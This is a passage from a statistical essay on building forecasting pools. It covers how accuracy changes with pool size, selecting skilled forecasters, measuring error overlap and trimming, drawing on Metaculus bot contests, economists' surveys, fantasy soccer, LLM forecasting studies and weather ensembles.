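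Metaculus ranked the bots on questions that the professionals had not answered, then tested teams of different sizes on the 99 they had answered, so that a bot could not rank highly through lucky answers to the test questions. The top bot alone scored −4.51. Teams of the top two to the top ten scored around −2, with the highest estimate for a team of four. Performance fell as teams grew beyond ten and levelled off at around 50 bots.

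The small teams' scores are too noisy to rank the teams. The official team of ten scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the slightly better score for four bots than for eight is weak evidence that four is better. The apparent gain from adding a second bot is also uncertain. Many bots were already small pools. Metaculus's own bots, for instance, each combined five of their own forecasts, which may have left less for a second bot to improve.

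The fall in score beyond ten bots is easier to trust because teams of 30 or more did worse than the top ten in the next season too. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives that season's scores as −0.26 for the top ten bots and −12.08 for a team of all 274. When the professionals gave an outcome a 60% chance, a score of −12.08 corresponds to a forecast of about 53%.

In spring, the teams used the median on yes-or-no questions, which made up 63 of the 99 questions. People often choose the median because a few extreme forecasts can't move it far. This works only if the bad forecasts are few or fall evenly on both sides of the good ones. Suppose ten strong bots forecast 80% and thirty weak bots forecast 60%. None of the weak forecasts is extreme, but the median is 60%, and it would be 60% whatever the strong bots forecast. In a team of 173, the top ten bots make up less than 6%.

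The median may not account for the whole decline, because the team-size curve combines all the question types, and the 27 numeric questions used an average of the bots' probability distributions instead. The decline could be steeper for one type than another. Still, the largest teams did worse even though most questions used a median.

Two features of the contest may have shaped the curve. Metaculus ran more than 60 of the bots itself, using the same prompt with different language models and sometimes different search tools. These bots probably made similar errors, so adding many of them would have removed little random error while outvoting the better bots. The contest also ranked bots by total points rather than average points, so some accurate bots placed low because they had skipped questions. One bot ranked 41st with an average good enough for the top five, although it had answered only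 51 questions and may have been lucky. The ranking therefore matched skill only roughly, and a ranking by true skill might give a different curve.

### Drawing the curve from one's own records

Someone building a pool can draw both curves from past forecasts. The questions must be the same at every pool size, or differences in difficulty will again affect the comparison. The forecasts should also have the same cut-off date, so that those in small pools aren't older than those in large ones.

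For random growth with a simple average and squared error, no resampling is necessary if every member answered every question, because the last section's formula gives the whole curve. One can find its floor, F, from the members' average mean squared error, s, and the error of the full pool of N members, V:

**F = (NV − s)/(N − 1)**

A random pool of n forecasters has an expected error of F + (s − F)/n, where s is the average error of a single forecaster and F is the value the pool's expected error approaches as n grows. Suppose twelve forecasters have an average Brier score of 0.25, and their simple average scores 0.195. Then F is (2.34 − 0.25)/11, or 0.19. A random pool of three would have an expected score of 0.21, and a pool of six would have 0.20. Going from six to twelve lowers the expected score by only 0.005. The formula gives the average result but not the risk of an unlucky pool.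 To estimate that risk, one can score every combination of each size, or a few thousand random ones if there are too many, and plot the middle half of the scores as well as the average.

The same procedure works for other pooling rules. With a median, the curve may zigzag, because an odd-sized pool uses its middle forecast and an even-sized pool averages the middle two. Becker and colleagues found these kinks in their median curves and got smoother curves with the mean. When using a median, comparing a pool of three with a pool of five is therefore safer than comparing it with a pool of four.

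Records usually have gaps. If one pool has forecasts only for quiet months and another has them for an epidemic wave, their average scores aren't comparable. Becker and colleagues therefore compared each pair of pools only on the dates they shared. If pool A averages 20 on those dates and pool B averages 25, A's ratio to B is 0.8. They then took the geometric mean of each pool's ratios to all the others and divided it by the same figure for the pool of all models. A result below 1 means the smaller pool did better than the full one.

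For the ranked curve, the ranking should come from earlier questions and the scores from later ones. Using the same questions for both can create a false turn in the curve. If twenty forecasters are equally skilled, some will still top the table by luck. A pool of the luckiest five will look excellent on the questions where they were lucky, and adding the other fifteen will seem to make the pool less accurate.

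Before choosing a size, one should check whether the differences on the curve exceed the noise. The best way is to start by subtracting one pool's score from the other's on each question, which removes much of the variation in difficulty. The next step is to redraw the list of questions at random a few thousand times, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the average difference each time. If its sign often changes, there isn't enough evidence to say which size is more accurate. Questions about the same election should stay together in each redraw, because one surprise can affect the scores on all of them. Even with 99 questions, the Metaculus contest showed no clear difference between teams of two and teams of ten, so someone with thirty past questions should expect to detect only large effects.

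## Keeping only the forecasters with the best records

The manager in the last section's example knew which ten engineers were best, but a real manager has only their past estimates. The obvious procedure is to rank the forecasters by past accuracy, keep the top few and weight them equally. Mannes, Soll and Larrick call this group a select crowd in *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014) and suggest keeping five people.

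Picking the best forecasters takes much less information than finding the best weights, which depend on the size of everyone's errors and on how much each pair's errors overlap. The manager only has to sort people roughly into better and worse. If the sixth-best engineer takes fifth place by mistake, the pool's accuracy barely changes, because the two engineers are probably about equally good.

### How luck affects a ranking

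A good record is partly skill and partly luck, and the luck doesn't carry over. Forecasters at the top of a ranking therefore tend to do worse next time, and those at the bottom tend to do better, even if nobody's skill has changed. This is called *regression to the mean*.

Suppose 50 forecasters have long-run Brier scores that average 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.02. On any one question, luck moves a forecaster's score relative to the others' with a standard deviation of 0.2. Over 25 questions, the standard deviation due to luck in a forecaster's average score falls to 0.2/√25, or 0.04, which is twice the standard deviation in skill. Skill then accounts for 0.02²/(0.02² + 0.04²), or one-fifth, of the variance in the records. The best estimate of a forecaster's true lead over the average is therefore one-fifth of the lead in the record.

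The top scorer will typically have an excellent record of about 0.10 but a long-run score of about 0.18. Someone in the group probably has a long-run score near 0.155, but 25 questions are too few to identify that person reliably. The top five have an average long-run score of about 0.185, so keeping five people instead of one worsens the average member's long-run score by only 0.005.

Averaging the five wins back much more than that. As the first section showed, a simple average's Brier score equals its members' average score minus their spread. Let D be the spread of a very large pool of forecasters like these. A pool of n drawn at random has an expected spread of D(1 − 1/n), so five forecasters already provide 80% of D, and fifty provide 98%. If D is 0.025, the expected scores are:

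| Questions in the record | Top forecaster alone | Average of the top five | Average of all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.176 |
| 4 | 0.191 | 0.173 | 0.176 |
| 25 | 0.180 | 0.165 | 0.176 |
| 100 | 0.168 | 0.156 | 0.176 |
| 400 | 0.160 | 0.149 | 0.176 |

*(Skill and luck follow normal distributions, and the top five disagree with each other as much as any other five. With no record, the choice is random.)*

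In this example, a record of four questions is enough to pick a top five that beats the full pool, even though luck accounts for 96% of the variance in such a short record. The top forecaster alone needs a record of about 42 questions to beat the full pool, and never does as well as the top five.

More generally, keeping the top k of N forecasters beats averaging all of them if

**average true lead of the top k > D(1/k − 1/N)**

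where the lead is measured against the average forecaster. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.025 × 0.18, or 0.0045. In the notation of the second section, D is s(1 − r), so it depends on the error correlation. Here r is 0.875, which means that averaging has little error to remove and a small group loses little by being small. If r were 0.5, D would be 0.1 and the top five would need a lead of 0.018. A 25-question record gives them a lead of only 0.015, so the full pool would win. Large differences in skill favour a small group, and weakly correlated errors favour a large one.

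### Economists, and how far back to look

Mannes, Soll and Larrick compared the best single judge, five selected judges and the whole crowd in simulations and in 90 existing data sets. Select crowds of five did well across a wide range of conditions. Their advantage over the whole crowd was modest, at least in average absolute error, so their reliability is as much a reason to use them as the size of the gain. In the abstract for a talk, *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Soll (2013) says that people are often sceptical of averaging and prefer to follow one perceived expert. He and his co-authors usually found averaging to be better, although following one expert can also work well.

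Some of the data came from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* gives Soll's account of that test, in which the researchers ranked economists by their accuracy over the previous five quarters. The average of the ten best was more accurate than the average of everyone, and adding more economists in order of rank made it less accurate. When the researchers added economists at random, a larger crowd was always better. The two curves in the last section showed the same pattern, but this time anyone could have drawn up the ranking beforehand. Soll says the method is meant for choosing from 30, 40 or perhaps 100 people. A manager with six engineers has little to gain from it, since the top five would be nearly everyone.

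Olsson and Loveday (2015), in *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods*, report that Mannes, Soll and Larrick got the best results with about 5 to 13 economists on an index that combined seven economic variables, so the group doesn't have to be exactly five. Groups of that size already get most of the benefit of averaging.

Olsson and Loveday also ran their own test on American and European surveys of professional forecasters, covering growth, inflation and unemployment over several horizons, in 30 combinations. For each combination, they ranked the economists by past mean squared error, chose whichever group of two to nine had the lowest past error, and compared its next forecasts with those of the whole crowd. A ratio below 1 means the selected group did better.

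| Record used for the ranking | Average error ratio | Combinations in which the selected group won |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter | 0.84 | 83% |
| Last four quarters | 0.84 | 87% |
| Last eight quarters | 0.91 | 77% |
| All past quarters | 1.01 | 73% |

If skill were constant, the longest record should have given the best ranking. It didn't, possibly because an economist's relative accuracy doesn't last. Someone whose model suited the calm years before 2008 may have had no advantage afterwards, so ranking them on their old successes would be misleading.

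But the short records may look better here than they would in practice. Many of these forecasts were for a whole calendar year, and economists forecast the same year several quarters in a row. An economist who was close to the eventual growth figure in spring would often still be close in summer. A ranking based on the spring forecasts would pick out that economist, but nobody could make that ranking until the year was over.

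The selected groups were also very small, averaging two or three members, which Olsson and Loveday suspect held the method back. Choosing the group size with the lowest past error tends to favor a lucky pair, just as choosing the person with the lowest past error favors a lucky individual. Fixing the size at five or ten in advance avoids this.

### Finding skilled people in advance

A much larger test comes from fantasy soccer, where each participant, called a manager, picks an imaginary team of real players and earns points when those players do well. Every week the manager names one player captain, and that player's points count double. In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, Goldstein, McAfee and Suri treated each choice of captain as a vote and asked whether anyone could find a better group of voters before the season began.

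They used a formula to predict each manager's skill from the number of seasons played and the average ranking. It explained only about a fifth of the variance in scores. They fitted the formula to earlier seasons, used it to rank 61,635 managers they had left out, and then followed those managers' captains through the 2012/13 season.

A manager picked at random earned 212 points from captains over the season. Choosing the most popular captain among all 61,635 managers earned about 280 points, and copying a random manager from the top 100 earned about 277. Each top-ranked group of 10,000 or fewer managers earned more than 300 by choosing its most popular captain, yet 93% of the managers in the top 10,000 earned 300 or less on their own.

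So a weak prediction of skill was enough to improve the crowd, as in the table above. Leaving people out also did little harm, since a vote among 30 random managers performed about as well as a vote among all 61,635. The exact margin is less certain, because a season has only 38 weeks of captain picks, and a few lucky weeks could account for much of the gap between 280 points and 300.

Goldstein and colleagues also use a simple model to show how informed voters can harm a vote. Managers independently choose between two players. The best manager is right 80% of the time, an edge of 30 percentage points over a coin toss, and each later manager's edge is 2% smaller than the previous manager's. A majority vote is most accurate with the top 61 managers. Lower-ranked managers are still right more than half the time, but adding them makes the vote less accurate, and a large enough crowd does worse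 than the best manager alone.

The cut-off follows from a rule of thumb that another voter helps only if their edge is more than about half the group's average. The votes' combined edge grows with the number of voters, n, and the random noise grows with √n. One more voter therefore raises the noise by a fraction of about 1/(2n), and has to raise the combined edge by at least the same fraction to help. The 61st manager only just qualifies, with an edge of 8.9 points against an average of 17.4 over the first 61.

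The strongest evidence for selection comes from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Each season, the project took the top 2% of its forecasters and grouped these "superforecasters" into teams. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) used the first three seasons to identify this elite and the fourth to test it. The elite crowds were more accurate than crowds about three times as large made up of other forecasters. This was true when the project pooled stated probabilities and when forecasters traded in a prediction market, where the price serves as the forecast.

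Some of the advantage may have come from how the superforecasters were treated rather than how they were selected. Being called a superforecaster could make anyone work harder, and the teams shared information. Teamwork can't be the whole explanation, though, because elite forecasters also did better in the market, where they worked individually. As Atanasov and colleagues point out, finding them took thousands of forecasters, hundreds of questions and several years, and a smaller search would identify top performers less reliably.

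### Why the best Metaculus users did not beat the crowd

Metaculus users have long records too, but selecting from them has been less successful. For each yes-or-no question, one can rank users by their reputation score when the question opened and recompute the community prediction from only the top 5, 10 or up to 30. There were 1,033 questions with at least 50 forecasters, including 175 with at least 200.

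The top five had worse Brier scores on average than everyone else combined. Larger top groups did better. The top 30 beat everyone else on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters but lost to them on questions with more. No top group clearly beat the full community prediction, and on questions with at least 100 forecasters the top groups did worse on average. Removing the 5 to 30 users with the lowest reputations also made the community prediction slightly worse, although one would expect it to help.

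The reputation score contained useful information, but discarding everyone else's forecasts was a poor way to use it. Ten top-ranked users did much better than ten random ones, and the crowd became less accurate without its top users. A separate Metaculus formula, which gives more weight to people with good records and also extremizes, beat the other methods in most comparisons.

One possible reason is that reputation is a noisy measure of skill. It is based on points relative to other users, and people who answer a question late usually earn fewer points than those who answer early, however good their forecasts are. New users also start with a reputation slightly below zero. Removing the users with the lowest reputations may therefore have removed many newcomers along with the bad forecasters. Ranking users by Brier score, the measure used in the test, might have worked better.

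Stale forecasts are another likely cause, because a small group often lacks the recent forecasts to which the community prediction gives more weight. If each user updates about once every 60 days, at random times, the newest of five forecasts will be 12 days old on average, and the newest of 200 will be about seven hours old. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* found that the simple average of everyone's forecasts on 54 questions scored 0.331, where chance scored 0.465 and lower scores were better. Averaging only the newest 30% of forecasts lowered the score to 0.276, and only three individuals did better.

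Pooling by the median also puts small groups at a disadvantage. If private errors follow a normal distribution, the median of five forecasts has 43% more random error than their mean. In a crowd of 200, the median still has more random error than the mean, but both have so little that the difference hardly matters.

Newcomers and low-ranked users may also know something that the regulars don't. If so, they would improve the crowd in the same way as the weaker but uncorrelated engineer in the second section.

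The results only hint at which of these explanations are right. Staleness and the median should do less harm as the group grows, which fits the steady improvement from the top five to the top 30. Neither explains why removing 30 low-ranked users from a crowd of several hundred would do any harm. A poor ranking or lost information is a more plausible cause there, though the harm was small and may not need much explanation.

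Metaculus users are also mostly unpaid and choose when to forecast. An organisation that pays ten good forecasters to answer on the same afternoon avoids stale forecasts, at least on that day. If it needs an accurate probability throughout the next two years, it will have to pay them to keep updating or use a crowd that updates anyway.

### When one model beats the pools

In some contests the best individual beats nearly every pool. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked AI language models and people to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. They collected the predictions in autumn 2025, while the fundraising was under way. Each model compared every pair of projects twice, and its ranking ordered the projects by number of wins. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual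 rankings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Forecaster or pool | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini | 0.77 |
| Top three models | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best human investor | 0.67 |
| Best of three human investors | 0.45 |
| 346 managers, pooled | 0.19 |

Only the pair at 0.77 beat its better member, and the difference was not statistically significant. Pools of all the models, all the people, or both together scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding weaker members often made a pool worse, as it did for the large teams of Metaculus bots. Csaszar and colleagues conclude that choosing the best model is better for this task than simple averaging or voting.

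The top three models did slightly worse together than any of them did alone (GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini each scored about 0.71). This can happen because the first section's guarantee, that a simple average does at least as well as its average member, applies to squared error, not rank correlation. GPT-5 may also have been the wrong model to add to the successful pair. Most of the GPT-5 models ranked the projects very similarly, so the rankings from GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini probably outweighed Gemini's.

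But nobody knew that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model until the fundraising ended. With only 30 projects, its lead over GPT-5 could easily have been luck. Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 new projects, and the models' scores in the two samples had a rank correlation of about 0.54. Gemini's score fell to 0.63, behind a version of GPT-5 at 0.69, and GPT-5 Mini's fell from 0.71 to 0.49. Choosing the first winner would still have worked fairly well, but the runner-up turned out to be a mediocre forecaster. A proper test of selection would rank the models on the first sample and compare the top one, the top five and all of them on the second.

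Which forecasters rank best also depends on the measure. The managers' pooled ranking had a correlation of only 0.19, but its top five projects raised 85% as much as the five that raised the most, compared with 50% for the best investor's top five. An investor who can back only five projects should rank forecasters by how well they pick winners, and may not need them to distinguish between weak projects.

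### Checking whether a record is good enough

A manager can estimate from past forecasts whether a small group of top forecasters is likely to beat the full pool. Suppose 40 forecasters have answered the same questions. The manager randomly splits the questions in half and computes everyone's Brier score on each half. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.25. The full record is more reliable because it is twice as long, and a standard formula (twice the correlation, divided by one plus the correlation) gives a reliability of 0.4. If the top five lead the average forecaster by 0.05 on the full record, their expected true lead is 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.02.

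The manager then compares spreads. The top five should beat the full pool if their expected lead plus their own spread is greater than the full pool's spread. If the full pool's spread is 0.039, the top five need a spread of more than 0.019. Five random members would have a spread of about 0.032, so five fairly independent thinkers should easily exceed 0.019. Five who trained together and use the same model may not, and the manager should then keep more people, however good the five are.

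A random split shows whether skill differences are real, but not whether they last. To check that, the manager can rank people on the earlier questions and score them on the later ones. In *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, Huang, Broomell and Golman describe an established track record as one in which accuracy is both known and stable. A long record helps only while accuracy is stable. If the early ranking doesn't predict later scores, the manager should try ranking people on recent questions, and keep everyone if that fails too.

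Ranking forecasters individually also can't reveal which ones make nearly the same forecasts, because two who always agree will have equally good records. Budescu and Chen deal with this in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* by scoring each forecaster on their contribution to the crowd's accuracy.

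## Choosing forecasts whose errors differ

To avoid keeping five near-duplicates, a manager has to know how much the forecasters' errors overlap. The best evidence comes from past questions that they all answered, but the forecasts themselves provide some evidence before any outcome is known.

### Measuring overlap on past questions

The c from the second section is the average, over past questions, of the product of the two forecasters' errors, where each error is the forecast minus the outcome. Dividing c by the geometric mean of the two forecasters' mean squared errors gives a correlation between −1 and 1.

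A spreadsheet's correlation function gives a different number because it first subtracts each forecaster's average error, which removes any bias the two forecasters share.

Disagreement is easier to see than overlap, and it can mislead. Suppose engineers A, B and C estimated the same four repairs.

| Actual days | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 34 | 54 | 36 |
| 120 | 114 | 94 | 124 |
| 40 | 46 | 66 | 36 |
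| 110 | 106 | 86 | 104 |

The errors of A and B correlate at 0.99, even though their estimates differ by 20 days on every repair. Both overestimate the short repairs and underestimate the long ones. Their simple average has a mean squared error of 226, compared with 26 for A alone. A and C differ by only 6 days on average, but their errors are uncorrelated, and averaging their estimates halves the mean squared error to 13.

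If two forecasters have mean squared errors of v₁ and v₂, then

**average squared gap between their forecasts = v₁ + v₂ − 2c**

For A and B this is 26 + 626 − 252, or 400. For A and C it is 26 + 26 − 0, or 52. A wide gap can therefore mean that two forecasters' errors overlap little, or just that one forecaster is inaccurate.

Four repairs are far too few to estimate a correlation reliably. Even with 25 questions, the estimate of a true correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.15, so a measured value from 0.2 to 0.8 would be unsurprising. With a record of that length, a manager can spot a near-copy but can't reliably choose between candidates with correlations of 0.4 and 0.5.

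On yes-or-no questions, the error correlation c can't be negative, because two probabilities can't fall on opposite sides of the outcome. Two people with Brier scores of 0.20 whose forecasts typically differ by 14 percentage points have an error correlation of about 0.95. If they typically differ by 24 points, it is about 0.86. Even with correlations this high, averaging lowers the Brier score to 0.195 in the first case and to 0.186 in the second. It therefore makes more sense to compare candidates with one another than to look for a correlation near zero.

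### Comparing forecasts before the outcomes are known

A manager can measure the gap between two forecasts before the outcome is known. Combined with past accuracy, the gap gives an estimate of the overlap, c. Suppose two engineers each have a past mean squared error of 100, and the average squared gap between their estimates for next year's repairs is 40. If both stay as accurate as before, c will be (100 + 100 − 40)/2, or 80. If the average squared gap were 150, c would be 25, and they would make a much better pair.

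Kang, Cao and colleagues (2020) made more elaborate use of these gaps in *Forecast with Forecasts*. They used data from the M4 competition, a 2018 contest on 100,000 time series, and a pool of eight forecasting methods, which form 28 pairs. For each series, they calculated every pair's average squared gap as a share of the total for all pairs. They then trained a program to set the methods' weights from those 28 numbers, using a part of each series where the methods' errors were known. From those errors, the program learned which patterns of disagreement favoured which methods, rather than simply rewarding disagreement. The resulting forecasts were about as accurate as those from an earlier system that used 42 statistics on each series' history.

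Without any record, the remaining clue to whether errors will differ is how people make their forecasts. Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, recommends combining methods that differ substantially and draw on different sources of information. A manager could ask each engineer which cost database they use, whether they visit the site and what they assume about winter. Two engineers who give the same answers will probably miss in the same direction. Different answers are weaker evidence that their errors will differ, since a late steel delivery can make both miss in the same direction even if they have nothing else in common.

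### Why disagreement often goes with larger errors

Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, found that the average forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters tended to be less accurate when economists disagreed more, which suggests that spread does not itself make a pool accurate. They compared the spread of forecasts with the error of the simple average, using forecasts of US output in current prices from 1968 to 2019, with an average of about 37 economists per forecast. They measured the relationship with rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecasts with more spread always had larger errors.

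| Forecast for | Number of forecasts | Economists | Simulated forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 205 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Two quarters ahead | 203 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Four quarters ahead | 196 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

*(Rank correlation between the pool's spread and its error.)*

The last column shows why this is not evidence that disagreement does harm. For each forecast, Reia and Fontanari replaced the economists with the same number of simulated forecasters, who had the same expected spread but made independent errors centred on the truth. Such forecasters are nearly ideal members of a pool, yet their spread and error rose together even more closely than they had with the economists. The average of independent estimates tends to miss by more when the estimates are more scattered. Economists may also both disagree more and miss by more in quarters that are harder to forecast.

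Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction Diversity and Selective Attention in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found no significant correlation between spread and the crowd's error in three guessing experiments, and describe this as disagreeing with the diversity prediction theorem. The result can't contradict the theorem, which is an identity and doesn't determine whether questions with more spread will have larger errors.

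The simulated crowds had about the same spread as the real crowds of economists but were about ten times as accurate, because the economists shared errors. Across 8,650 forecasts of ten economic indicators, the economists' average beat most of the individual economists 67% of the time, while the simulated average beat most of the simulated forecasters almost every time.

Diversity therefore helps in the sense that, of two pools whose members are equally accurate on the same questions, the one with more spread has the smaller error. A manager who looks for spread without checking accuracy will tend to hire people like engineer B.

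### Trimming a pool by accuracy and overlap

A simple way to use both measurements is to remove the inaccurate members first, then the near-duplicates. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2020), in *Why do some combinations perform better than others?*, tried this on the nine methods behind the best combination in the M4 competition. They screened out methods with low accuracy or highly correlated errors, then took a trimmed mean of the remaining forecasts, leaving out the most extreme ones before averaging. The smaller pool was almost as accurate as the original combination and easier to produce.

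It also carried less risk of a very bad forecast, but so did a trimmed mean of all nine methods. The lower risk therefore probably came from the averaging rule rather than the screening.

In *Another look at forecast trimming for combinations*, Wang, Kang and Li (2022) object to screening forecasts for accuracy and overlap separately, because an inaccurate forecast may still improve the pool. Their procedure tests forecasts together. It requires a stretch of past data that wasn't used to fit the forecasting methods and is the same length as the period to be forecast.

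1. Start with all the members.
2. Remove the erratic ones. For each member, calculate the variance of its absolute errors. Remove any member whose variance exceeds the pool's upper quartile by more than 1.5 times the distance between the quartiles.
3. Calculate the mean squared error of the simple average of those that remain.
4. Leave out each member in turn, recalculate that error, and find the member whose absence gives the lowest result.
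5. If leaving that member out lowers the error by at least 5%, remove it and return to step 4. Otherwise stop. Also stop when only two members remain.

Engineer B passes step 2 because errors of 24 to 26 days are large but consistent. In step 3, the pool of A, B and C has a mean squared error of 108. Removing A raises it to 173, removing C raises it to 226, and removing B lowers it to 13, so B is removed. A rule based only on increasing the spread would instead remove A and keep B and C, the two engineers who disagree most.

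Wang, Kang and Li compared five versions of the procedure on 103,826 series from three forecasting competitions. One pool had 6 or 15 closely related models, depending on the series, and the other had nine methods of different kinds. The scores are absolute errors divided by those of a naive forecast on the earlier data, so lower is better.

| What the trimming considered | Related models | Mixed methods |
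|---|---|---|
| Nothing (everyone kept) | 1.570 | 1.650 |
| Erratic errors only | 1.533 | 1.616 |
| Accuracy only | 1.519 | 1.516 |
| Spread only | 1.749 | 2.244 |
| All three | 1.518 | 1.516 |

Trimming for spread alone was much worse than not trimming. Trimming for accuracy alone, which doesn't require calculating overlaps, did practically as well as the full procedure. The averages mostly reflect the M4 competition, which supplied nearly all the series. On the smaller M3 competition, the full procedure did slightly worse than not trimming in both pools.

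Wang, Kang and Li suggest a test for whether to consider more than accuracy when choosing forecasts. They divide the pool's spread by its members' average squared error, which gives the share of that error that a simple average removes. They recommend trimming by accuracy alone if the share is below 0.2, and using the full procedure if it is above 0.5. Between those values, the choice makes little difference. The economists' growth forecasts in the second section would fall in the first group, because averaging could remove at most a fifth of their error.

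The evidence for the upper threshold is weak. Among the quarter of series with the highest ratios, the full procedure had a significantly better average rank than trimming by accuracy. But where the two kept different members, the full procedure did better on only 50.5% of the series.

### The AI model that was hardest to replace

AI forecasters may make similar errors because companies train their models on similar material. Aitchison and colleagues asked which models to use with a limit of five forecasts per question. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament, all resolved between May and July 2025. The five models tested were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with extra training in forecasting. Each model forecast every question three times, using the same background research.

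Aitchison and colleagues scored all 101 ways to divide five forecasts among five models, with no more than three from any one model. The best combination had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The researchers then measured how hard each of these models was to replace by finding the best combination without it.

| Model left out | Points lost |
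|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 1.7 |
| Specially trained model | about 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | under 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | under 0.1 |

On this scale, always answering 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. A gain of 1.7 points is small, like giving every outcome 70.8% instead of 70%. Grok 4 contributed the most, even though it ranked only third on its own. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made similar forecasts, so a pool that lost one could give the other more weight.

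A separate test of three-model mixtures fits this explanation. Mixing Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5 gained at most about 0.6 points over the better of the two. Adding the specially trained model gained about 2.7 points.

Aitchison and colleagues attribute Grok 4's value to errors that differ from the other models', but they measured how far its forecasts differed, not its errors. A model's forecasts can differ from the rest because they are wrong, as engineer B shows. The replacement test is better evidence because it uses outcomes. The team would not have lost 1.7 points by leaving out a model that was merely wrong.

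The size of the effect is uncertain. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best of 101 teams on the same questions they used to score it, so luck probably contributed to the winning team's score. They give no confidence intervals, and describe the ranking of contributions as robust but the exact sizes as only indicative. Even the ranking may be less robust than they suggest. If the difference between two teams' scores had a standard deviation of 10 points across questions, its average over 113 questions would have a standard error of 0.94 points, and a lead of 1.7 points would be less than two standard errors. The researchers also work for Mantic Technologies, an AI forecasting company with an interest in showing that a well-chosen mixture beats a single model anyone can buy.

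Someone assembling a pool of AI models today should repeat the test on current models rather than reuse the same pool. A new version of Grok may forecast much more like its competitors, and the only way to find out is to compare their forecasts on a fresh set of resolved questions.

### When a less skilful weather model helps

Weather forecasters also choose between more forecasts from one model and forecasts from several. They run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and use the share of runs that predict a warm summer as its probability. Hagedorn, Doblas-Reyes and Palmer (2005), in *The rationale behind the success of multi-model ensembles in seasonal forecasting*, compared 54 runs of one European model with 54 runs drawn at random from seven models. They tested forecasts of above-average summer temperatures in the tropics from 1987 to 1999. The single model's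 Brier score was 17% lower than the score from always forecasting the historical frequency, and the mixture's was 22% lower.

Running a model more times reduces the effect of uncertain starting conditions, but every run shares the model's flaws. For tropical summer rainfall, a pair of poor models could do worse than the same number of runs from one of the best models, but every combination of three models beat an equal number of runs from a single model.

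A model can also look poor on one test and do well on another. Hagedorn and colleagues ranked the seven models' forecasts of sea temperature in part of the Pacific for eight combinations of season and forecast length. Six of the seven came first at least once, and one that came first twice also came last once. The model that never came first was among the best at forecasting air pressure over Europe.

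Adding a model that is worse at everything can also improve a pool if the models are overconfident. An overconfident model's runs cluster too tightly, often around the wrong value. Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller (2008) showed this in *Can multi-model combination really enhance the prediction skill of probabilistic ensemble forecasts?*, using artificial forecasts whose skill and overconfidence they could set. A pool could beat its best model only if the models were overconfident. Real seasonal temperature forecasts gave the same result.

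An example shows why overconfidence matters so much. Suppose a model forecasts either a 90% or a 10% chance of a warm summer and favours the correct side 70% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.25, no better than always forecasting 50%. A second model also forecasts either 90% or 10% but favours the correct side only 65% of the time, so it scores 0.29. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, their simple average scores 0.20. When the models disagree, the average is 50%, so a mild error replaces one model's confident mistake.

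Suppose instead that both models are calibrated, so that the first gives 70% or 30% and the second gives 65% or 35%. The first scores 0.21 alone, and averaging the two forecasts lowers the score only to 0.205. Most of the earlier gain came from correcting overconfidence. The small remaining gain comes from the second model's separate information.

The weak point in the 2008 result is whether calibrated models have separate information to add. In *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales*, Weigel gives a simplified account of the theory in which every model detects the same predictable signal. Calibrated models would then make the same forecast, apart from chance differences between runs, and pooling them would gain almost nothing. In *Comment on 'Can multi-model combination really enhance the prediction skill'*, Weigel and Bowler (2009) made two revised versions of the artificial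 forecasts. Pooling calibrated models could help in the first version but not in the second. They suggest that the first may suit forecasts days ahead, and the second forecasts of a whole season.

To help the pool, a poor model must also pick up the predictable signal and be poor only because it is too confident about it. Weigel gives the example of a model that can't reproduce El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific that makes some seasons predictable. Adding it to models that can would reduce the pool's skill. In the example above, adding a second model that gives probabilities of 90% or 10% but favours the correct side only half the time would worsen the score from 0.21, for the calibrated first model alone, to 0.26.

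A manager can also correct overconfidence directly. Replacing the first model's 90% with 70% lowers its score from 0.25 to 0.21 without a second model. Weigel and colleagues found in 2008 that widening a model's range of forecasts did not match the gain from pooling. Weigel later reported that a fuller correction, which adjusts the centre of the range as well as its width, often did as well as pooling or better. The errors of real models overlap so much that pooling cancels less of them than it would in theory. Weigel cites evidence that combining correction with pooling may work best, so it makes sense to correct a pool's calibration before judging whether a new member adds anything.

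### Climate models that share code or run hot

Seasonal forecasters usually have 20 to 40 years of past forecasts for measuring accuracy and overlap, but climate scientists who project warming many decades ahead have no comparable record. Weigel calls their pools "ensembles of opportunity", made up of whichever models research centres could afford to build and run. Adding or removing a model can noticeably change the range of projected warming.

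Equal weighting in such a pool counts each model once, but models are not always independent. Research centres borrow code from one another, and some submit several versions of one model. Related models can repeat the same error, which the average then counts more than once, just as it counted one person's forecast twice when the engineer was copied in the second section.

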